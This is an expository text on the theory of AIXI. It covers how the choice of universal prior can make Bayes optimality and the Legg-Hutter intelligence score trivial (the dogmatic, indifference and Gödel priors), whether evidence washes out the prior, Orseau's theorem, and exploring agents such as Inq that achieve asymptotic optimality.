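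Because of this result, Pareto optimality no longer supports the case for AIXI, since an agent that does nothing is also Pareto optimal. The result also weakens the argument from Wald. His theorem is useful when many policies are dominated, because one can then discard those and look for a good policy among the Bayes-optimal ones and their limits. When no policy is dominated, this may discard nothing. The result does not affect Savage's argument, which does not use dominance in this way, or the calculations of what information is worth. Both take the agent's probabilities as given.

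Hutter wrote in 2003 that the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI was the choice of horizon. The choice of prior is now known to be another significant source, because the Legg-Hutter score and balanced Pareto optimality both change with the prior. The commenter who compared different ways of dividing up uncertainty concludes that designers cannot realistically hope for an agent that handles every trap, but can aim for one that is optimal relative to their own beliefs after considering the evidence. How good this advice is depends on those beliefs and on how well the designers can put them into a prior.

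## Whether the choice of prior makes Bayes optimality trivial

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can be Bayes-optimal under one universal prior and do almost as badly as possible when judged by another. For almost any policy, their method gives a prior under which that policy is optimal or nearly optimal. This makes Bayes optimality as trivial a standard as Pareto optimality, which every policy meets, if someone chooses the prior after looking at the policy, but not if they fix it beforehand.

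### The dogmatic prior

Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, for instance one that never does anything, and let $\xi$ be the mixture from an ordinary universal prior. Leike and Hutter add an environment, here called $\rho$, that depends on $\pi$. As long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would, $\rho$ produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$. Once the agent deviates from $\pi$, the reward is 0 at that step and forever after.

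The new mixture gives weight $1/2$ to $\rho$ and weight $\varepsilon/2$ to $\xi$, for some small $\varepsilon$:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

These weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a prior allows. The new prior is still universal, because every environment keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the weight it had in $\xi$.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and has seen the history $h$. Since $\rho$ has copied $\xi$ all along, $\rho(h) = \xi(h)$, and Bayes' rule gives $\rho$ the posterior weight

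$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\rho(h)}{\tfrac12\,\rho(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The history cancels out, so this weight never changes while the agent follows $\pi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent gives weight 0.909 to $\rho$, which punishes any departure from $\pi$, and 0.091 to $\xi$.

If the agent continues with $\pi$, it expects the same value as an agent with the ordinary prior would, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, because $\rho$ and $\xi$ agree about what will happen. If it takes some other action $a$, $\rho$ contributes nothing to the expected value, and $\xi$ contributes at most 1 times its weight:

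$$V^{*}_{\xi'}(h a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, departing from $\pi$ is worth at most 0.091, so the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only Bayes-optimal one whenever $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is above 0.1. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because fear of punishment makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

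For example, let $\pi$ be the policy of waiting forever next to the button that can be pressed repeatedly. Suppose the agent is in environment A, where each press gives a reward of 1, and waiting has a value of about 0.5 under the ordinary mixture. Under the dogmatic prior the agent waits forever. After a million steps it has received a reward of 0.5 at every step, as it expected, and it still gives probability 0.909 to the hypothesis that a press would ruin it. A single press would refute $\rho$, because the reward would be 1 instead of 0, and the agent would then have the same beliefs as one with the ordinary prior.

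In one of Leike and Hutter's further examples, an agent predicts the bits of a sequence and gets reward 1 for each correct prediction. If the dogma is a policy $\pi$ that gets only every third bit right, the agent averages a reward of 1/3 per step, less than it would get by tossing a coin. In another example, an agent with a row of levers can get stuck on any lever that gives some reward. An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes the dogma in the prediction task. When $\pi$ is about to predict wrongly, such an agent has nothing to lose by departing from it, and it then learns that no punishment follows.

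The proof requires $\pi$ to be computable, since otherwise no program could determine when to start the punishment. It also uses a class of environments slightly larger than the computable ones, so that the class contains the mixture $\xi$. Leike later removed this second requirement. In his version, each environment has a copy that punishes departures from $\pi$, and a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the environment's weight moves to that copy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the punishing copies make up 0.9 of the new mixture, and departing from $\pi$ has a value of at most 0.1.

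### The indifference prior

A second construction makes all policies equally good, but only for an agent with a finite lifetime, meaning one that gives no weight to rewards after step $m$. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. One can define a universal prior by feeding random bits as a program to a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Leike and Hutter alter the machine so that it treats the first $m$ bits as a key. The machine runs the remaining bits as a program as usual, but swaps the agent's action for the other one at each step where the key has a 1.

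Since all keys are equally likely, the swaps completely scramble the agent's actions. For a lifetime of one step, every world in which pressing the button is rewarded has an equally probable counterpart in which waiting is rewarded instead. The agent expects the same rewards whatever it does, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

This prior is more fragile than the dogmatic one. It works only for the lifetime $m$ used to build it, and an agent that lives longer has preferences again. The altered machine also has no programs of length $m$ or less, which Leike and Hutter consider unnatural.

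### One prior for each policy, or one prior for all

The results differ in which policies they cover and in whether the prior may depend on the policy.

| Lifetime | What one chooses first | What then exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | A computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$ | A universal prior under which the value of $\pi$ from the first step is within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
| Finite | Any deterministic policy $\pi$ | A universal prior under which the actions of $\pi$ are the only optimal ones, after every history that $\pi$ can produce |
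| Finite | Only the lifetime | A single universal prior under which every policy is optimal |

Only the indifference prior, in the last row, makes all policies optimal at once. The other two results require a different prior for each policy, and under any one of these priors, policies can still differ greatly in expected value. Leike and Hutter illustrate this with an environment where the first action determines whether the agent gets reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever. If a universal prior gives this environment weight 0.999, every deterministic policy has an expected value either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

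The result in the first row is only for near-optimality, and for an infinite lifetime it cannot be strengthened to exact optimality for every computable policy. Leike reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Some policies meet the weaker versions of asymptotic optimality, so they are not Bayes-optimal under any universal prior. Strictly speaking, Bayes optimality therefore excludes some behaviour even if one may choose the prior freely.

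But an observer could never detect this exclusion by watching an agent act. For any deterministic computable policy and any number of steps $k$, a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes the policy's actions uniquely optimal under the dogmatic prior for the first $k$ steps. Any finite record of behaviour therefore fits some universal prior. This is consistent with Savage's theorem that coherent preferences determine a unique prior, because the theorem uses the agent's complete ranking of acts, whereas a record of behaviour shows only which act the agent ranked highest. If the agent that waits by the button also had to choose between bets on what would happen if somebody pressed it, its choices would reveal its fear of punishment.

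### Intelligence scores under another prior

The Legg-Hutter intelligence score also depends on the prior. AIXI has the highest score when measured with its own prior, but Leike and Hutter show that its score can be close to the minimum under a different prior.

An agent that tries to minimize reward gets the lowest possible score. No computable policy matches this agent exactly, but one can come close by memorizing its actions for a long enough initial period. A dogmatic prior can then make AIXI imitate that policy. The policy's expected reward is positive because the mixture includes a world that gives reward 1 whatever the agent does, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps AIXI following it. Therefore, for every universal prior used to measure the score, there is another universal prior that, given to AIXI, brings its score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

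One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. If the measure gives this environment weight 0.99 and spreads the rest over all environments as usual, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.99. By a similar argument, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can under some measures.

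Given these results, the score is useless for ranking agents until someone chooses a prior. That choice fixes every policy's score, so the results do not imply that the ranking under a chosen prior is arbitrary.

### Fixing the prior in advance

The theorems are compatible with Bayes optimality being a demanding standard, provided that the prior is fixed in advance. Although requiring an agent to be optimal under some prior or other excludes almost nothing, requiring it to be optimal under a particular prior excludes nearly all behavior that conflicts with the beliefs that prior expresses. With the irreversible button and $p = 0.01$, for example, an agent that presses at once gives up an expected value of 0.49, so it fails the standard even if pressing at once is optimal under a different prior.

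Recent papers such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) claim only this relative kind of optimality for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter's results do not contradict that claim.

Fixing the prior answers the objection that Bayes optimality is trivial, but leaves open why anyone should accept that prior. There are also many universal priors, though the phrase "the universal prior" can suggest there is only one. The usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ depend on program lengths, which differ between programming languages. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) therefore begins its definition by fixing a universal Turing machine, which amounts to fixing a language.

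### Natural machines and short translations

The choice of language has a limited effect on prediction. If one machine can run another's programs with the help of a translation program of $c$ bits, its shortest program for any output is at most $c$ bits longer than the other machine's. This is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. On a computable, deterministic sequence, Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which uses a universal prior, makes at most a number of errors proportional to the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. A change of language that adds four bits to every program therefore raises this bound by only a few errors.

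Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem can hold for AIXI. A sequence predictor receives the next bit whatever its prior, so the data soon correct a bad one, but an agent with a bad prior may never take the action that would correct it. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* notes that researchers in sequence prediction commonly replace one form of Solomonoff's prior with another that agrees with it up to a constant factor. A dogmatic mixture and the ordinary one also agree up to constant factors, because each contains the other with positive weight, yet they can prescribe opposite actions forever.

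Perhaps one could exclude bad priors by requiring a natural machine, with no special provisions for a favoured policy. Leike and Hutter describe the machines behind their two priors as unnatural. In an ordinary programming language, a program that punishes pressing a button should be about as long as one that punishes waiting. If a language made the first program ten bits shorter than the second, the first would get about a thousand times as much weight. But this requirement needs a general criterion for which languages are ordinary.

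One proposal is to start from a reference machine $U$ and accept another machine $U'$ only if a short program translates between them. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for the translation in each direction, and Leike adds bounds for a third prior, which he calls the Gödel prior:

| Prior | Extra bits to run $U'$ on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on $U'$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, rounded up |
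| Indifference | $K(U) + K(m)$ + a constant | $m$ |
| Gödel | $K(U) + K(\mathrm{PA})$ + a constant | 0 |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on $U$ itself, and PA is Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers.

Requiring that $U'$ be easy to run on $U$ would exclude a dogmatic prior for a very complicated policy, but not one for doing nothing, which is a simple policy. It would not exclude the indifference prior either, because even a large number such as $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ has a short description. Requiring instead that $U$ be easy to run on $U'$ would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because every ordinary program becomes $m$ bits longer. But it would hardly affect the dogmatic prior, because ordinary programs become only four bits longer with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten bits longer with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. A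 dogmatic prior for doing nothing can therefore pass both tests, unless the limits are so strict that they also exclude many harmless machines.

The Gödel prior shows that the length of a translation between two universal machines can indicate little about how differently the resulting agents behave. AIXItl, the resource-limited version of AIXI, runs a program only after proving that the program does not overstate the value it will achieve. Leike constructs this prior by altering the universal machine so that it first spends some steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search always fails and the new machine gives exactly the same outputs as the old one. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot verify any program, however much time and space it has, and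 takes no action at all.

Requiring short translations also leads to a regress, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge, because someone has to choose the reference machine. If that choice is the dogmatic machine, it passes the test trivially. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter translations more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines. Machines that others simulate often would then count as natural, but no stable distribution exists.

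Even without a general definition of which languages are natural, we can reject a language with a built-in punishment for pressing buttons as unreasonable, just as we can reject a rigged die without a theory of fair dice. But this is a judgement about particular priors, and it will be hardest to make where people disagree about which dangers are real.

### Whether evidence washes out the prior

Bayesians often reply to worries about subjectivity that people with different priors will come to agree as evidence accumulates. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. If an observer gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, then the observer's forecasts of the whole future converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. A universal prior meets this condition whenever the true environment $\mu$ is in the class,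 because $\xi$ is always at least $w(\mu)$ times $\mu$.

For an agent that acts, the theorem concerns the future under a particular policy. Write $\mu^{\pi}$ and $\xi^{\pi}$ for the probabilities of what happens when the agent follows $\pi$ in $\mu$ and in $\xi$. While the agent follows $\pi$ in $\mu$,

$$\sup_{E}\,\Big|\,\mu^{\pi}(E \mid h_{<t}) - \xi^{\pi}(E \mid h_{<t})\,\Big| \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1},$$

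where $E$ ranges over all events that could happen from step $t$ on. The convergence of the agent's value estimates for $\pi$ follows from this, since values are averages of future rewards under these probabilities. Two agents with different universal priors that both follow $\pi$ in the same environment, and see the same history, will therefore eventually agree about what $\pi$ will bring.

Agents with different priors may still disagree about what would happen if they acted differently. The dogmatic prior is an extreme case. While both agents follow $\pi$, an agent with mixture $\xi'$ makes exactly the same forecasts as one with mixture $\xi$ from the first step, so there is no disagreement in their forecasts for evidence to resolve. Yet the agent with $\xi'$ is almost certain that any departure from $\pi$ would lead to permanent punishment, and the other is not. These beliefs can last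 forever because following $\pi$ only tests beliefs about what happens under $\pi$.

AIXI may never behave optimally in an environment to which it gives nonzero prior probability, although *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) states that it eventually does so in any such environment. In the example of the button that can be pressed repeatedly, a dogmatic prior with a small enough $\varepsilon$ gives environment A positive weight but still makes the agent wait forever, for half the reward it could have. Such cases also refute an old conjecture about AIXI's convergence in all computable environments, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts.

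Leike says that a theorem of Hutter's has caused great confusion because its original statement did not make clear which policy generates the history. A Bayes-optimal agent can learn to act optimally from the history of a policy that explores enough, but its own policy may not explore enough.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* denies that there is one correct prior and proposes a "pure learning" phase instead. A human operator would override the agent's controls and make it try various actions until it stopped wrongly expecting punishment. In the button example, one forced press would be enough.

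However, no fixed length of training would be enough for every universal prior. A prior can withstand $n$ steps of training if $\rho$ is changed to copy $\xi$ for the first $n$ steps, whatever the agent does, and to punish departures from $\pi$ only after that. The weight of $\rho$ is then still 0.909 after training. For a given prior, a sufficiently long phase of thorough exploration works, because it makes the agent's estimates accurate for all policies, including those it has not followed. But Leike points out that the agent cannot tell when it has explored for long enough, since that depends on the unknown environment. Forced exploration also assumes that the actions are safe to try. In environment B, the operator's press of the irreversible button would destroy the prospects that the training was meant to protect.

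### Belot's objection to convergence theorems

The philosopher Gordon Belot thinks that convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesians even where untried actions play no part. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013), an observer sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence has some property, such as being constant from some point on. The bits arrive whatever the observer does. A theorem guarantees that the observer assigns probability 1 to eventually getting the answer right and sticking to it.

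Belot shows that every prior nevertheless fails for infinitely many sequences. An observer is open-minded about whether a sequence is eventually constant if no finite amount of data could permanently settle the question for them. An adversary can show such an observer zeros until they think the sequence is at least as likely as not to be eventually constant, then show more varied bits until they think this is unlikely, and keep alternating forever. For an open-minded prior, such failures are even typical in a topological sense, which does not depend on any probabilities, although the observer must assign them probability zero.

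Belot objects that Bayesian theory requires a kind of arrogance, because Bayesians are not allowed to admit any chance of failing in the long run, even when they can see that the problem is intractable. He does not blame them for failing, since other methods face the same difficulty.

An agent with a universal prior avoids these failures if the world is computable. It gives positive probability to every computable sequence, and the sequences on which it fails have total probability zero, so none of them is computable. To keep fooling it, the adversary would have to calculate the agent's forecasts, which no program can do. But the agent relies on the assumption that the true environment is in its class. If that assumption is wrong, the agent cannot discover the mistake by doubting that it will converge, because it gives zero probability to failing to converge.

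The dogmatic agent has a different problem. Belot mentions an observer who sees the results of coin tosses and has to judge both the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the bias but not the denomination, and a sensible Bayesian expects this. In the same way, an agent that waits forever may know that it will never find out what pressing would have done. It isn't arrogant about its future knowledge, so making it more modest in Belot's sense would not make it press.

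Several philosophers have defended Bayesianism against Belot. In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that Belot's argument depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who reject this rule may doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. They can still use Savage's theorem to justify having a prior, because it requires only finite additivity. Elga adds that giving up the rule does not make Bayesianism more vulnerable to the charge of subjectivity. His reply does not work for AIXI as usually defined, because AIXI's mixture adds up the weights of countably many environments and obeys the rule. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) also objects that the modest beliefs Elga proposes can converge to certainty in something false.

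Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, instead criticize Belot's notion of what is typical. By his topological standard, the proportion of ones in a typical sequence never converges. They argue that his conditions therefore require extreme, and so immodest, beliefs about long-run frequencies. As an alternative, they propose that rival opinions should respond to new facts in a way that can resolve disputes, and they use the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins to explain how this can happen.

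This alternative fits the dogmatic agent better than Belot's does. An agent with an ordinary prior and one with a dogmatic prior could settle their dispute about the button immediately if both saw somebody press it. As long as neither presses it, they share plenty of evidence, but none that bears on the dispute. So a Bayesian who answers Belot completely has shown only that people with different priors will agree about what they observe, while the case against AIXI's prior is mainly about what AIXI never observes.

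### Judging by the evaluator's prior

An evaluator does not have to share the agent's beliefs. An evaluator with mixture $\xi$ can calculate the expected value of the agent's policy under $\xi$, even if the agent chose that policy by maximizing value under $\xi'$. Anyone who thinks the button is probably harmless will then assign a low value to the policy of the dogmatic agent that waits forever.

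An agent can fail because it chooses badly given its beliefs or because its beliefs are bad. Testing whether the agent is Bayes-optimal under its own prior detects only bad choices, while evaluating it under the evaluator's prior detects both problems and shows how much expected value the agent loses when its beliefs differ from the evaluator's. For example, under the prior of the designer who gives environment A a probability of 0.6, a more pessimistic agent that waits beside the irreversible button loses 0.1 in expected value.

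There is a general limit on this cost. Suppose the weights in each prior add up to 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to any set of environments. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the evaluator and the agent can differ by at most $\delta$ about the value of any policy. They might overrate the agent's choice and underrate the best policy by this much, so

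$$V^{*}_{\xi} - V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi'}}_{\xi} \le 2\delta.$$

If the priors differ by at most $\delta = 0.01$, an agent that is Bayes-optimal under its own prior is within 0.02 of the best possible value under the evaluator's prior. Small errors in the prior therefore cannot cause large losses from the first step. But a short translation between two languages does not make $\delta$ small. In Leike's version of the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ordinary programs need only four extra bits, yet $\delta$ can be as large as 0.9, which is too large for the inequality to guarantee anything.

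Using the evaluator's prior moves the subjectivity to the evaluator without removing it. For any version of AIXI, some evaluator's prior gives it a score close to 0, such as one that puts nearly all its weight on the environment that punishes AIXI's first action. But an evaluator can often defend a prior in ways that the agent cannot. A team deciding whether to build an agent can argue about its own assumptions, consult evidence the agent has never seen and compare the results under several priors. If the agent does well under every prior the team takes seriously, the differences among those priors don't affect the decision. If it does well under some and disastrously under others, the team knows which assumptions to examine.

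One can also accept that Bayes optimality is subjective. Savage's theorem does not imply that all coherent people share a prior, and it does not rule out the dogmatic agent's beliefs. Hutter would then have to give up his claim that AIXI is universally optimal. According to Leike, AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior, so one has to regard it as a relative theory of intelligence. On this view, someone who thinks the agent should press the button has to argue that its prior is wrong, not that it is acting irrationally.

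## The case for requiring eventual optimality

To be asymptotically optimal, an agent must eventually act optimally in every environment of the class. An agent that waits forever beside the repeatable button in environment A, for example, fails this standard even if its prior favored waiting.

An asymptotically optimal agent may still use a prior to choose its actions. A bad prior can delay it, perhaps for a very long time, but not forever. Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* why a Bayes-optimal agent lacks this protection. Because it discounts the future, it has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and depends heavily on its prior. If it then explores too little, it keeps the prior's biases. They suggest adding an exploration component, as does *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Laurent Orseau proved that no choice of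 prior can replace this component.

### Orseau's theorem

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, refuted this and extended the result to any prior fixed at the start. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and reward in a principled way. Leike gives a short proof of the theorem as it appears in Orseau (2013), *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*.

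The proof uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions. Action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2. Action $\alpha$ starts an expedition that gives no reward for $n$ steps, whatever the agent does, and then returns the agent to where it was. An expedition that starts at step $t$ lasts $n = H_t(1/t)$ steps, so at most a fraction $1/t$ of the agent's remaining discount weight falls after it ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an expedition that starts at step 1,000 lasts 688 steps, and one that starts at step 1,000,000 lasts 1,375. The best policy is to always take $\beta$, and its value is 1/2.

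Suppose that a Bayes-optimal agent in $\mu$ sets out on infinitely many expeditions. Whenever it sets out, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, so at late departures the estimate must be close to zero. But $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted everything the agent has seen, so its posterior weight is never below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. The agent could always follow the best policy for $\mu$, and therefore

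$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\,V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; \frac{w(\mu)}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is a fixed positive number, so the estimate cannot approach zero. This is a contradiction, so the agent must stop exploring and always take $\beta$ from some step $t_0$ on.

Now let $\nu$ be an environment that is identical to $\mu$ until $t_0$, but in which taking $\alpha$ after that leads to reward 1 forever. The agent never takes $\alpha$ after $t_0$, so it sees exactly what it would have seen in $\mu$ and behaves in the same way. It gets 1/2 at every step when it could get 1:

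$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \tfrac12 \quad\text{for all } t\ge t_0.$$

Since this shortfall never shrinks, averaging over time or over random outcomes does not remove it, and the agent fails all three versions of asymptotic optimality. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually treats its present course as good enough and further exploration as not worthwhile.

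The environment $\nu$ depends on the agent, because $t_0$ depends on the prior. An agent whose prior gave most of its weight to $\nu$ would do well in it but fail in some other environment. The theorem also holds only for classes large enough to contain such environments, and Bayes-optimal agents can be asymptotically optimal in some smaller classes.

### An agent that stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues give an example with numbers. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some step $i$, and 1 from step $i$ on. The agent does not know $i$. It gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 will never pay, and probability

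$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

to each possible starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ Discounting is geometric with $\gamma = 0.9$, and steps count from 0.

At step 0 there is a probability of 1/4 that action 1 already pays. If it does, the agent can repeat it forever, for a value of 1. If not, the agent loses one step's reward and can go back to action 0, for a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Trying action 1 once is therefore worth

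$$0.25\times 1 + 0.75\times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore explores early in its life.

Suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a total prior probability of 1/204, and "never" had 1/2, so "never" now has probability 102/103. If the agent tries action 1 again at any later step, its value is at most

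$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than the 0.5 from action 0. Taking action 0 teaches the agent nothing, because every remaining hypothesis predicts the same reward for it. The calculation is therefore no more favourable at step 200 or step 1,000,000, and the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 in fact begins to pay at step 150, the agent gets half the available reward from then on.

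The agent can reach this point before step 100. After a failure at step $n$, "never" has probability $(n+2)/(n+3)$, so by the same bound, a failure at step 9 or later is enough to end exploration. More patient agents explore longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 99 or later is enough, and with $\gamma = 0.999$, a failure at step 999 or later.

A different prior over starting steps would change these numbers but not the outcome, as long as it gives "never" a positive probability. The starting steps' probabilities add up to at most 1, so the total for those after step $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If action 1 fails at a late enough step, the agent will therefore be almost certain that it will never yield a reward.

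### Is stopping a fault?

Cohen and colleagues think that an agent behaves reasonably when it stops exploring because the risk is too great, and their example supports this. After the failure at step 100, another attempt has an expected loss of about 0.0495, from the reward the agent gives up if action 1 never yields any. This is at least ten times the expected gain, which is at most 0.0049. People also stop checking things that have failed often enough, and few would call them irrational if one of those things would later have worked.

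Leike and Hutter's diagnosis supports the opposite answer. The probability of 1/103 depends on the prior as well as the failed test, and an agent that stops testing will never get evidence that this probability was too low. The loss also continues indefinitely. If action 1 starts giving reward at step 150, a single test at any later step would end the loss, and the agent would give up one step's reward to make it. A designer who wants the agent to be useful for years may well think the test is worthwhile.

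But the designer's complaint may be about the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight, so the agent cares little about being useful for years. A designer who cares about the more distant future should use a larger $\gamma$, and one who expects late changes should use a prior that makes them more likely. Both adjustments make the agent explore for longer. Whether stopping is good judgement or a fault then seems to depend on whether the prior and discount factor match what the designer believes and wants.

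Asymptotic optimality requires more than either adjustment can provide. The agent must keep testing action 1, however small the probability of a change becomes, because the class includes the environment in which action 1 starts to give reward at step one trillion.

### Testing forever, for a whole horizon at a time

According to Leike, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. If it explored only finitely often, the environment could change after it stopped exploring. If it explored too briefly each time, it could miss a reward that comes only at the end of a long sequence of actions.

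He illustrates this with a class of environments in which the agent can stay where it is for a small reward or take a path that gives no reward along the way. With $\gamma = 0.99$, let staying give a reward of 0.05 per step and let the path be 230 steps long. In environment $\nu_k$, the path is open from step $k$ onward, and an agent that enters it while it is open gets a reward of 1 per step forever after reaching the end. In $\nu_\infty$, the path never opens. A reward of 1 per step forever, starting 230 steps from now, is worth about 0.1, twice as much as staying, so an open path is worth taking. But an agent that turns back after 229 steps learns nothing, because the environments look the same until the end. An agent that completes the path and finds no reward rules out only the $\nu_k$ in which the path was already open when it entered, so it has to keep repeating the whole trip.

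The agent has to explore at the right moments as well as often. A common method in reinforcement learning is to take a random action with a small probability, for example $1/t$ at step $t$. Such an agent explores infinitely often, but Cohen and colleagues point out that it can miss features of the environment that appear only at increasingly rare moments. If an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the probability that the agent never explores at one of those steps is about 0.29. Exploring more often does not solve the problem in general, since the opportunities can be rarer still. Simple methods work in finite Markov decision processes, where the next observation depends only on the current state and action and the agent may see the same states again and again. But in a long conversation, the other person never returns to exactly the same state.

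Methods that work in general environments therefore mostly rely on the agent's own uncertainty. They measure the expected information gain of a course of action, which is how much the agent expects following it to change its probabilities for the different environments. The agent can then explore when it has something to learn.

### Which forms an agent can attain

Tests that last a whole horizon are hard to reconcile with strong asymptotic optimality, which does not allow the agent's value to keep dropping. Lattimore and Hutter used this conflict to prove that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment. In their first environment, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. If the agent starts a run of "down" long enough to cover a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value at that point is at most 3/8, while the optimal value is 1/2. A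 deterministic agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal can therefore make only finitely many such runs. A second environment looks the same to this agent, but one more such run would unlock a reward of 1 forever. Always going down would be worth at least 3/4 there, and the agent gets at most 1/2.

This 2011 result rules out the strong form for deterministic policies under any computable discount function, but not for randomized policies. Later work found an agent for each form. BayesExp (Tor Lattimore, 2013) normally acts Bayes-optimally, but explores for a whole effective horizon whenever the expected information gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random from the posterior and acts optimally for it for an effective horizon before picking again.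 Leike proves that it is asymptotically optimal in mean, however fast the horizon grows. (Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly asymptotically optimal, which is a different property.) In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, and proved that it meets the strong form if its effective horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting.

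The condition on BayesExp excludes the discount function $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, under which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Each test then takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far, so the average shortfall cannot go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal under this discount function. A more far-sighted agent has more trouble learning to act well in the long run because it has to look further ahead each time it checks whether something has changed.

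Inq succeeds where deterministic agents fail because its probability of exploring can go to zero while it still explores infinitely often. At each step it considers expeditions of every length $m$, including those it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^{2}(m+1)},\ \eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

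where $\eta$ is a constant, and otherwise acts Bayes-optimally. The first term ensures that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. Inq does not commit itself to finishing an expedition, and has to make the same random decision again at each of the $m$ steps. This matters for the strong form. The agent described earlier, which sometimes began a run of a hundred bad pulls, failed the strong form because its value dropped each time it was locked into such a run.

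The prior must have finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain about which environment it is in. If the expected gain from some expedition did not go to zero, Inq would keep some chance of completing it and would go on learning without limit, which is impossible. The expected gain from every expedition therefore goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. By then the agent can accurately predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps, which is enough to choose well when the horizon is bounded. Cohen and colleagues say that any prior works if it gives every environment a positive weight. But their proof uses finite entropy, so they make the weights fall slightly faster with complexity than AIXI's usual $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

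A simplified version of the dogmatic prior shows how Inq escapes a bad prior. Suppose the agent gives probability 10/11 to an environment that punishes any press with reward 0 forever, and 1/11 to environment A with its repeatable button. Waiting does not change these probabilities, so a Bayes-optimal agent never presses. But a single press would reveal which environment the agent is in, and its expected information gain is about 0.30, measured with natural logarithms. With $\eta = 1$, Inq presses with a probability of at least 0.30 at every step. Its reason to explore remains as long as it waits, so it will almost certainly press within a few dozen steps, even if the punishment is real.

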